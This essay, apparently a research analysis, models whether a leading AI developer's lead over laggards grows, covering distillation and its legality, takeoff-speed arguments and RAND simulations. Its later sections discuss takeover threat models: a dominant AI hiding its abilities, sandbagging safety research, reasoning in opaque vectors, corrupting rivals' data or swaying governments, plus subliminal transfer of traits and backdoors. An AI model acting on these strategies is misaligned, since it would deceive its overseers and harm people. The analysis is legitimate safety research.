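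Trade-secret law protects information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers, so they hardly qualify. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if copiers obtained full reasoning traces that the developer keeps private, but he wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. In September, Anthropic alleged that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai had done this. If its account is right, a trade-secret claim is stronger than he thought, although no court seems to have decided such a case.

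Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of service also restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. A customer who breaks those terms breaches a contract but doesn't normally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read that law as covering people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not people who misuse information they were allowed to see.

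Getting back in after a ban is riskier. Sokhansanj thinks using false accounts or other people's credentials to get past a cut-off could lead to civil or even criminal liability. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions under the same law for defendants who had used other people's details to get protected records from a public website. Even with a strong case, the law would be hard to enforce against a company whose staff and assets are in China, which is one reason officials talk about sanctions.

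He thinks the government should help developers identify fraudulent accounts and shield developers from antitrust suits when they share what they find. He opposes giving them a new property right in their models' outputs. Such a right would also apply to American start-ups and universities, and the leading developers built their own models on other people's published work.

### Whether the alarm is justified

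People on both sides have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic had long supported chip controls, and in its February disclosure it argued that distillation explained the Chinese progress others took as proof that the controls had failed. A ban on distillation would also protect American companies from cheaper competitors. Sokhansanj warns that hasty measures would serve the companies more than the public. He also cites Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other.

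His main evidence that the alarm may be overstated is that DeepSeek makes some of China's best models, yet the February disclosure attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it. The September report weakens this argument because it attributes over 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, though some of those served DeepSeek's customers. The February figure may leave out most of DeepSeek's copying, or DeepSeek may have started copying on a large scale only later. If it started later, its earlier models would still be evidence that a laggard can do well with little help from Claude.

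CNAS argues that firms in such a competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if they didn't benefit from it. Their effort shows that they expect to benefit, but not that the benefit is large. Using Claude's answers may just be cheaper than paying experts to write training examples. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, pointing to advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said the company couldn't quantify them precisely, according to Fox News.

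Stopping the copying could also hurt the leader in the long run. The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can't overtake the boat that pulls them. Chinese firms that lose access would have to build their own training methods, which might make them better able to pass the leader. The article adds that if Chinese progress depends on American models, America could slow down for safety without losing its lead, because China would slow down too. A leader that stopped the copying would give up that option. These risks would matter only if the laggards had enough chips to make their own methods work.

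### How to tell whether a defence works

A fall in harvested data is an early sign of success, but the result that matters is a longer lag. Harvesting could fall without lengthening the lag, for example because copiers had collected more than they needed, or because they may get the same help from another American model. Anthropic's counts can't be used to detect either, so other developers would have to publish theirs, preferably with outside auditors who test how much data they can extract themselves.

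Any effect on capability will also take time to appear. Laggards still have the text they gathered before October 2026, and a new training run takes perhaps three months, so the first models that the defences could have affected much should come out in 2027. Judging the effect will take several releases from several firms, measured on private tests, because the uncertainty in one model's score can be larger than the whole benefit of distillation.

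A direct comparison of models trained with and without distilled data would give clearer evidence. But no outsider has a Chinese developer's starting model or data, and CNAS estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A smaller experiment could train an open-weight model on outputs that an American developer agreed to supply. It would at least show how much worse the model performs when it gets only 1% or 10% as much of that text.

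Comparing skills takes even less effort. The copying campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and long tasks, so a successful defence should slow the laggards most in those areas. If they fall behind equally in everything, a shortage of chips is the more likely cause. This distinction matters because the Commerce Department's November rules could lengthen the lag at the same time as Anthropic's defences, and the effect of the rules could be mistaken for that of the defences.

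ByteDance may be a useful comparison because in July its founder ruled out distilling other companies' models. The defences against distillation should therefore hardly affect it, while the new chip rules should affect it at least as much as they affect its Chinese rivals, because it rents so much computing power abroad. If firms that relied on Claude lose ground to ByteDance during 2027, that will be good evidence that the defences work.

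## Combining the estimates: when the gap widens, holds or closes

The gap widens when the leader's advantage in research speed exceeds what the laggards gain by copying, and it stops growing once the two are equal. They seem roughly equal now, with a gap of 8 to 10 ECI points. If self-improvement makes the leader several times faster, the gap will widen unless the laggards' research and copying speed up too. Nobody has measured whether copying would speed up.

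### The length of the lag and the length of the takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged whether rivals could close on a leading project by comparing the usual lag between projects with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from about human level to far above it. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the first project finishes before the next one begins, but if it is much longer, several projects go through it together. Bostrom classed takeoffs as fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries).

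Nick Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on his book *Superintelligence*, gives one reason: AI may pass a *crossover* point, after which it does much of the work of improving itself and each gain adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom also expected the lags between AI projects to resemble the years or decades that have separated countries developing the same technology. He therefore thought a single winner likely unless the projects joined forces beforehand.

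If the laggards stay about seven months behind, as they are now, a three-month takeoff would end before they had started theirs. In a two-year takeoff, they would be about 70% of the way through, measured in time, when the leader finished. The remaining 30% of the time could still contain most of the gain if progress kept accelerating.

Bostrom's rule is a good first check, but it treats the lag as fixed, when it may change during the takeoff. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, pointed out that before the crossover most improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving about as fast as the leading project. Commenting on the same post, Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone. A company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90% if AI research suddenly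 became the most valuable thing to own. He thought a slow change wouldn't matter much.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Christiano expects a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people infer that no project would get far ahead, since nobody did during the Industrial Revolution. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's speeds but disputed the inference. He put the chance that a single project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

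He began with military history, judging that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He thought the Germany of 1939, for example, would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the combined forces of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between four months and three years should give the same advantage as 30 years did then. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

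A project could keep its lead without innovating faster than everyone else combined, because it could use whatever others published and keep its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would hardly speed up, because people and institutions would still work at their usual pace. He also thought the leader could live on investors' money for about five years without selling what it knew. The laggards might pool their research, but he expected that to be harder than a trade embargo, since AI progress depends more on a few talented people talking face to face.

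In his example, a one-year lead shrinks to six months midway through the takeoff, and he equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months equals 5 to 50 years. The six-month lead meets his 30-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified a bigger mistake that none of his critics had noticed. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the first car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, its lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks greatly in time. The wind represents published research, which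 every project can use.

Suppose that published research supplies 90 ideas a year, the leader adds 10 secret ones and the runner-up adds 8. The leader is 30 ideas ahead, so the runner-up needs 3.7 months to have as many ideas as the leader has now. If all discovery then becomes ten times as fast, the runner-up needs only 11 days to gain those 30 ideas. A year later the lead has grown to 50 ideas, but the runner-up could gain that many in 19 days.

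Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. In the example, the answer is the same either way, because 30 years of progress at the old speed is about 3,000 ideas and the leader is only 50 ahead.

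The argument still works if the leader does much of the world's important research itself. Kokotajlo thinks a company doing 30% of that research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He adds that the company could gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and trickery, so it wouldn't need to defeat a major country in a war. He still expects leaks to speed up less than research. That makes a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, though he isn't sure it outweighs the automatic shrinking of the lead.

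### An equation for the gap

A simple equation can keep track of the gap and the lag together:

yearly change in gap = (leader's speed − laggard's own speed) − k × gap

Speeds are in ECI points a year, and the laggard's own speed excludes gains from copying. The *imitation rate*, k, measures how quickly copying closes the gap. At k = 0.75, a laggard 8 points behind gains from copying at a rate of 6 points a year. The laggard has less left to copy as the gap shrinks, so copying alone would close about half the gap in a year if the leader stood still.

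The gap stops changing when copying exactly makes up for the difference in speed:

settled gap = (leader's speed − laggard's own speed) ÷ k

Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year and the laggard gains 9 by its own efforts. With k = 0.75, the gap settles at 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 points, or 6.4 months at the leader's speed. These values are illustrative, chosen to match the measured gap. Each case in the table starts from that gap and changes the speeds or the copying.

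| Case | Leader's speed | Laggard's own speed | k | Gap after a year | Settled gap | Settled lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 15 | 9 | 0.75 | 8 | 8 | 6.4 months |
| Only the leader speeds up fourfold | 60 | 9 | 0.75 | 40 | 68 | 13.6 months |
| Leader's and laggard's research speed up | 60 | 36 | 0.75 | 21 | 32 | 6.4 months |
| Leader's research and copying speed up | 60 | 9 | 3 | 17 | 17 | 3.4 months |
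| All three speed up | 60 | 36 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 1.6 months |
| Present speeds, no copying | 15 | 9 | 0 | 14 | none | none |

When both sides' research speeds up but copying doesn't, the lag stays at 6.4 months and the gap quadruples, which matches Kokotajlo's two cars. With no copying, the gap grows by 6 points every year without limit.

In the case where only the leader speeds up, the lag first falls from 6.4 months to 4.6, although the gap nearly triples to 23 points over the same 4.6 months. If both sides' research speeds doubled every year and k stayed at 0.75, the lag would settle at 3.7 months and the gap would double every year.

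We can't infer k from the present gap alone. A laggard that gains 12 points a year by itself and copies at k = 0.375 would also be 8 points behind, and so would one that gains 3 points and copies at k = 1.5. If only the leader sped up, to 60 points a year, the gap would grow toward 128 points for the first laggard and 38 for the second, which relies more on copying. Gan's illustrative 11% a month implies a k of about 1.4.

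Losing one kind of copying would lower k without reducing it to zero. If distillation keeps the laggards 4 to 7 points closer, blocking it completely would widen the settled gap from 8 points to between 12 and 15, which means k would fall to between 0.4 and 0.5. The gap would take years to widen that far, growing by only about 2 points in the first year.

METR found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, which we can roughly check against the measured gap. If the leader had gone from 15 to 30 points a year in October 2025 and nothing else had changed, the gap would now be about 19 points. If the laggards' own research had doubled in speed too, it would be about 12. The measured gap is still 8 to 10 points. Either the faster progress hasn't reached released models yet, copying has sped up as well, or METR's figure is too high, but released models alone can't show which explanation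 is right.

The equation probably overestimates the laggard's progress when the gap is large. To hold the gap at 68 points, the laggard would have to copy 51 points of progress a year, compared with 6 at present. If it could never copy more than 20 a year, the gap would keep growing by 31 points a year. The capacity gap in distillation is one reason to expect some limit on copying.

### Whether imitation speeds up with the leader

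The dispute is therefore mostly about k. A commenter on Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leading country progressed 100 times as fast as normal, engineers elsewhere would still need about as long as they do now to take a new product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete.

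The essay's author replied that faster growth would also bring products to other countries sooner. Copying is design work too, but it starts with more clues, such as a finished product or a public demonstration. He saw no reason why AI that makes designing from scratch 100 times as fast should speed up copying any less.

The author had assumed that the laggard's AI was about as capable as the leader's, while the commenter had been picturing people trying to copy a superhuman AI's work without one. The commenter then accepted that countries with their own equally good AI workforce might copy almost 100 times as fast. An AI somewhat behind the leader's would give a speed-up of between 1 and 100 times.

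A laggard's AI might not help it much if progress were extremely fast. The commenter gave an example from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development that he helped write. When the leader's research is running at 100 times normal speed, a project six months behind hasn't yet matched the best human researchers. The essay's author estimated that six months at that pace is worth about a millionfold increase in effective compute. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. He agreed that copying could then be too slow.

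Access to the leader's AI would also raise k. A foreign company could use it to copy products made elsewhere, as long as competing developers were willing to sell it.

So k depends on the AI the laggards have, and they get better AI only after a delay. Suppose again that only the leader speeds up to 60 points a year. After 4.6 months, the laggards reach the capability the leader had when its acceleration began, and the gap is 23 points. If that capability speeds up their research and copying fourfold, the gap falls to about 11 points in another six months and then approaches 8. The leader's advantage is temporary, but a 23-point gap might be enough for it to act decisively.

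If the leader's speed multiplied again before the laggards had caught up with the first acceleration, the gap would start widening again. Bostrom's comparison still applies, because laggards can keep pace by copying only if the takeoff is slow compared with their delay in getting similar AI.

Some steps will also be hard to speed up, such as a new training run, which takes about three months. While the leader gains 60 points a year, that delay alone creates a gap of 15 points. The lag can therefore settle at 1.6 months only if laggards can train and release models much faster than they do now.

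Copying will probably speed up, but less than the leader's research. AI can read papers, write training examples and test likely explanations of a rival's results, but it can't make the leader publish more. If both sides' research became four times as fast and k only doubled, the gap would settle at 16 points and the lag would be 3.2 months. Even that assumes laggards with far fewer chips speed up their own research as much as the leader does.

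### When a lead adds to itself

The cases in the table treat the leader's speed as fixed, but a leader with a better model also has a better AI researcher. Let b be the number of points a year that each point of the gap adds to the leader's speed advantage. The gap then settles at

remaining speed difference ÷ (k − b)

where the remaining difference comes from other causes, such as having more chips. If b is greater than k, the gap never settles. It grows exponentially, because each extra point adds more to the leader's speed than to what the laggards gain from copying.

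Cunningham and colleagues' estimates give a rough value for b. Each ECI point raises research effort by about 9%, which makes research about 5% faster after allowing for duplicated work (λ = 0.6). If software accounts for half of the 15 points the leader gains each year, b is about 0.4. The leader gains 6 points a year more than the laggard, and roughly 3 of those would then come from the gap itself.

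With k at 0.75, the gap still settles at 8 points, but it would settle at about 19 if b rose to 0.6 and grow without limit if b rose above 0.75. The likely error in b is large enough to matter. The 9% is probably too high, and the effect shrinks further when laggards use the leader's model for research.

A general acceleration also raises b. At four times the present speed, the same 5% would add four times as many points a year, so b would be about 1.6 and k would have to more than double to stop a runaway. A gap that is stable now could therefore become unstable even if better models added no more to research than they do today.

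### RAND's simulations

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, has the most thorough model of these feedbacks. It models a leading and a following bloc of countries after the arrival of AI that can replace human labour. Sytsma uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for a situation in which the gaps between the blocs keep widening and the follower can't restore the balance in time.

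Sytsma tracks four gaps: technology (x), the use of AI across the economy, or deployment (z), hardware (h) and income (y). Each is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 1 means the leader has about 2.7 times as much. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the first three change each year as follows:

change in x = λx × x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z = λz × z + ρ × x − τ × (any excess of z over h)

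change in h = λh × h + μ × y

The income gap depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings. For each simulation, a computer picked the values at random from these ranges, with every value in a range equally likely.

| Symbol | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
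| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If nothing else acted on the technology gap, it would close when λx is negative and grow when λx is positive. λx therefore plays the same role as b − k.

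The model has four regimes, because hardware can be plentiful or scarce and investment can adjust quickly or slowly. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

When it is scarce and investment is quick, they close only if

λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ

Slow investment doesn't change the conditions when hardware is plentiful, but it delays the widening of the income gap. When hardware is scarce and investment is slow, technology, hardware and capital all affect one another, and the conditions are too complicated to state as a short rule.

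In one of Sytsma's examples, a shortage of chips helps the follower catch up. He sets all three λs to −0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05. With plentiful hardware, λx × λz is 0.0225, which is less than β × ρ at 0.08, so the gaps widen. With scarce hardware, the corresponding figures are 0.015 and 0.01, so the first is larger and the gaps close. But if the leader put twice as much of its extra income into hardware, the figures would be 0.0075 and 0.02, and the gaps would widen again. The extra income would buy chips, which would allow more use of AI, and that use would improve the technology.

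Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. In about half, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. The gap closed in about 21%. In the remaining 28% or so, it was widening so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of simulations reaching a hundredfold gap from about 42% to 60%, but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

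Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a self-reinforcing technology gap. Another 80 got there through reinvestment in hardware, and two through learning from use. A shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about ten years with a self-reinforcing technology gap and about 14.5 years without one. The fastest cases took about three years.

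These shares depend largely on the range chosen for λx, so they are not probabilities. More than 62% of that range is positive, and with plentiful hardware any positive value makes the gaps widen. To set the upper limit, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's gain in software speed would survive copying and other diffusion, but how much survives is the main question in dispute. If he had assumed a tenth, the upper limit would have been about 0.2 and only 41% of the range would have been positive.

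The lower limit may also be too low for AI. Sytsma based it on how fast research loses its value in other industries, usually taken as 15% a year, and allowed up to 30%. Even at 30%, laggards 8 points behind would gain only 2.4 points a year from copying. They would have to make the other 12.6 of their 15 points a year on their own, with about a tenth of the leader's compute. That is hard to believe, so his simulations probably exaggerate how often a technology lead lasts.

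Sytsma lists other limits. The model keeps the λs constant however large the gaps get. He notes that if catch-up were stronger at larger gaps, a gap that would otherwise widen forever could end up very large but finite. The model also leaves out alliances and other countries' responses, measures income instead of military power, and assumes that AI remains under its owners' control.

### Acting early or late

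Sytsma also tested two ways the follower could hold the leader back. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other markets. He applied both to the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap, starting when the leader first had five times the follower's income.

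| Policy | Gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | Gap avoided, other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works well against a lead that depends on reinvested income, because it weakens several links in that loop. It is much less effective against technology that improves itself. In the self-reinforcing cases where strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. But the simulated denial policies lower λx by only 0.02 to 0.06, too little to turn most positive values negative. A follower that could interfere more with the leader's research might do better.

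Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. When technology reinforces itself, strong denial succeeds about 25% of the time if the follower starts early, roughly twice as often as if it starts when the income gap is fivefold. But when the lead depends on reinvestment, strong denial succeeds about as often at any of the earlier starting points, so a follower that could respond forcefully would have some time to work out which kind of lead it faced.

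## Applying the result to a dominant AI and human-built laggards

An AI acting for itself could probably stay further ahead of human-built rivals than any company could, because it could stop most copying and hold back the rivals' own research. A growing lead would make the AI very hard to beat in a contest, but it would protect the AI less well against rivals that become dangerous once they reach a certain level of capability, however far ahead the AI is by then.

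### The race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario with such a leader, drawing on trends, expert feedback and about 25 role-playing exercises. Its writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their median forecasts were later, and they have since moved those forecasts to even later dates.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain leads China's DeepCent by about six months in mid-2026. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the parameters of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2. About 25 compromised servers each leak roughly 4% of the file, and the theft takes less than two hours. The US retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little immediate damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

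By late summer DeepCent is only two months behind. Its AI makes research 10 times as fast as it would be with people alone, but OpenBrain's makes it 25 times as fast, and OpenBrain has twice as much computing power. The US has caught the last Chinese spy, so DeepCent must now train its own models. By November the lag has grown to three months.

After the theft, DeepCent trailed OpenBrain by two months instead of six, but it had fallen much further behind in capability. At OpenBrain's 2026 speed of 1.5 times normal, six months equaled nine months of ordinary research, while two months at 25 times normal equaled about four years. The four-year figure is slightly too high because OpenBrain was still speeding up.

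OpenBrain's next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person and has aims its makers did not intend. When staff find signs of these aims, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model, partly because DeepCent is so close behind. A human-built rival can therefore help a dominant AI by making that AI's owners afraid to switch it off.

In the ending where the race continues, the Chinese AI is also misaligned, and the two AIs strike a bargain between themselves disguised as a peace agreement between their countries. *AI 2027 Response* finds cooperation between OpenBrain's Agent-5 and DeepCent implausible because one side is so much stronger and the negotiations would be difficult. That objection is weaker if the Chinese AI could do serious damage before losing, since it would then have something to bargain with.

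### What changes in each estimate

The measured gap becomes unreliable when the leader has reasons to hide its abilities. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a superintelligent AI would conceal them until it could strike decisively. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it. A test score would show only the minimum such an AI can do.

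Self-improvement could become faster or slower. The AI would no longer have to wait for people to review its work, but, like its makers, it would risk building a more capable successor that didn't share its aims. Agent-4 solves this with 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed. *AI 2027 Response* suggests that the AI might instead hold back work on its own replacement. It could still make its existing software more efficient, but it would have to delay larger redesigns, and less cautious human developers might gain on it.

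The industrial lead depends on whether the AI has broken openly with people. While it stays hidden inside a company, the company's customers and investors pay for its chips and electricity. After an open break, it would have to run data centres, power stations and chip factories itself, or control the people who do. Until robots can do most of that work, it could lose much of its industrial lead by breaking with people. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 could perhaps seize power as soon as OpenBrain starts using it widely, but people could probably still switch it off, so it gains influence through good advice and lobbying.

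Copying would become much harder. An AI with no customers gives laggards no new outputs to train on, and leaks through staff stop once no one understands the work. Agent-4 reasons by passing itself long lists of numbers instead of words, and each list can carry over 1,000 times as much information as a token. A laggard that obtained those lists would struggle to train a differently designed model on them.

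If copying stopped altogether, the gap would keep growing as long as the leader stayed faster. But an AI acting for itself may still want customers. Agent-5 goes on sale to the public in 2028 and gains influence as people come to rely on it. Laggards could then train on its answers, though Agent-5 would decide what those answers contained.

A dominant AI could also do far more to hinder laggards than a company can by blocking accounts. It might break into their networks, corrupt their training data or turn governments against them. In *AI 2027*, the US government considers taking data centres from weaker American companies and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. An AI that officials trusted could recommend such a transfer, which would look like ordinary policy.

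People would still have published methods, saved outputs, older models and whatever chips the AI had not taken. The methods and models are the easiest to keep. Agent-2's parameters, at about 3 terabytes, would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Chips are easier to lose, because large data centres are hard to hide and need a lot of electricity. An old model gives laggards a starting point, but they can't run it or improve it much without chips.

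### Winning a contest and reaching a dangerous level

Rivals could threaten a dominant AI by winning a contest against it, for example over computer networks, weapons or resources. The outcome depends on the *relative gap* between them, because each side has to outdo the other. As that gap widens, the rivals' chances fall even if they are improving quickly.

Other threats depend on an *absolute level*. A laggard might become able to wreck data centres and chip factories, or to start its own self-improvement. The time until it gets there is

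time = (dangerous level − laggard's level) ÷ laggard's speed

The leader's level does not appear in this formula. A laggard that is 20 points below the dangerous level and gains 10 points a year will reach it in two years, whether the leader is by then 40 points ahead or 400.

The leader can still change the result by slowing the laggard down or by making itself harder to damage. A larger lead makes both easier, but the leader has to find every rival and act in time. Some kinds of damage are also easier to prevent than others. Better software can keep out a weaker hacker, but it doesn't stop a missile from destroying a data centre. Governments already have missiles, so a dominant AI would face some physical threats before any laggard improved.

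For the absolute threat, the lag matters more than the gap. When the leader passes a dangerous level, the forward-looking lag is how long it has before the laggard reaches that level too. If both sides' research speeds up together, the gap can grow while the lag shrinks. The leader is then safer in a contest but has less time to prevent the absolute threat.

A laggard may not need to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* argues that AI no more capable than people could defeat humanity by rivaling it in numbers and resources. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a human-level laggard might seriously harm a more capable AI. But running that many copies takes a lot of chips, so a leader that controlled the chip supply could limit the number of copies without making each one less capable.

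A laggard that started to self-improve would still stay behind if the leader kept improving at least as fast. It could catch up if it found a better method or kept improving after the leader slowed down.

### Whether a dominant AI would have close rivals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default if they build it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the case from their book. According to MIRI, rivals would matter to such an AI because people could build a second superintelligence with different goals, even if they could do nothing else to threaten it. An AI with an easy way to permanently eliminate all rivals would therefore probably use it.

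The threat people pose to a dominant AI depends on their absolute level of capability, because they are a threat as long as they can build another superintelligence, however weak they are now. This gives the AI a strong reason to stop rival projects, but it might only need to control the supply of chips to do so. MIRI's case that people would die also depends on the AI using the resources people live on and filling the Earth with its own industry.

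MIRI suggests thinking of a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists working at 10,000 times human speed, which would do about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that the nation's technology would advance more slowly than that, because physical tests take time, but expects it to need fewer tests. If one AI reached this level even a few weeks before anyone else, it would be unlikely to lose a contest with them.

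Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano expect many comparable systems instead, but for different reasons. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises the three positions.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sudden jump around human level, apart from self-improvement | Yes | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling every few weeks or months |
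| Many comparable systems | No | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about whether there will be a sudden jump. If there is one, the first project to make it may be far ahead of everyone else. If progress is smooth, projects that start close together are more likely to stay close, although *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* notes that very high fixed costs could still leave only a few of them.

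The evidence so far favours smooth progress, because no released model has held a long lead since GPT-4. But this is only weak evidence about what would happen once AI did all the research, or about models that developers keep secret.

*AI 2027 Response* argues that the AI 2027 scenario leaves out companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which would probably remain important. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a version in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors, each only a month behind at the start of 2027.

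Even a one-month lag could be a large gap. In the original story, OpenBrain is working at 50 times normal speed by September 2027, so a month of its work equals about four years of ordinary research. A competitor that far behind might lose any contest with OpenBrain's AI. But if it were improving just as fast, it would reach any dangerous level of capability only a month later, which would leave the leader very little time to stop it.

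### If capability reaches a ceiling

A faster researcher reaches the limits of research sooner. *AI 2027* considers the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4. If ordinary research would reach its limits after five to ten years, AI that made research 100 times as fast would reach them in about 18 to 37 days. After that, its speed would no longer help it, and slower researchers could catch up.

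Suppose the leader is ten years of ordinary research away from such a ceiling and works at 25 times normal speed. A laggard starts four years of research behind it, works at 10 times normal speed and copies nothing.

| Months from now | Leader's distance from the ceiling | Laggard's distance from the ceiling | Gap, in years of ordinary research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 14 years | 4 |
| 4.8 | 0 | 10 years | 10 |
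| 12 | 0 | 4 years | 4 |
| 16.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap more than doubles before it closes, and the leader spends a year alone at the ceiling. If the ceiling were 100 years of ordinary research away, the leader would spend 6.4 years alone there. A higher ceiling therefore gives the leader more time to make its advantage permanent.

The ceiling is probably well above human level. MIRI points out that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human player in three days. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book adds that no law of physics keeps machines below human intelligence. So by the time a laggard reached the ceiling, its owners might have no more control over it than people had over the leader.

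Lower, temporary ceilings may matter more. Agent-4 does research so fast that it soon approaches the limits of its own design, and further progress requires a new one. A laggard could gain ground while the leader looked for that design, especially if the leader was wary of creating a successor it couldn't control.

Once both sides reach the same capability ceiling, the leader relies on its industrial base to stay ahead. If it had 50% of the world's computing power and the laggard had 10%, it could run five times as many equally capable copies. If its industry also doubled during its year alone at the ceiling while the laggard's didn't grow, it could run ten times as many.

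A leader with a tenfold advantage should win most contests, but a laggard at the ceiling could still do grave damage. To prevent that, the leader would have to take the laggard's chips or cut off its electricity before the laggard reached the ceiling, and the laggard would then probably never reach it.

### Whether a distilled laggard is an independent rival

A laggard trained on the leader's outputs might acquire some of the leader's aims along with its skills. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies containing anything other than such numbers, train a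 student on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student chooses cats much more often than before, although it was never given the teacher's instructions. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for four animals in a smaller Qwen model. One hypothesis is that making a model more likely to write certain numbers unavoidably makes it more likely to write certain unrelated words.

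*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports the original work's finding that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a *base model*, the trained model from which developers made both. Later research traced the effect to a few *divergence tokens*, the places in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removes the effect.

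Skills can pass between models in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained a student with the same base on the teacher's answers to general instructions. In the most successful version, the student's counting accuracy rose from about 27% to 60%. The skill didn't transfer to a Nemotron model, which has a different base. It scored 9.5% after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for a control that learned from an unmodified Qwen model. The paper also found that *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, can transfer subliminally.

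A shared base may not be strictly necessary. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) mapped one model's vocabulary onto the vocabulary of a model that divides text differently. Across eight pairs of tokens, the trait transferred on average 41% as well as it did between models with the same vocabulary. This is much weaker evidence about ordinary distillation, which doesn't use such a mapping.

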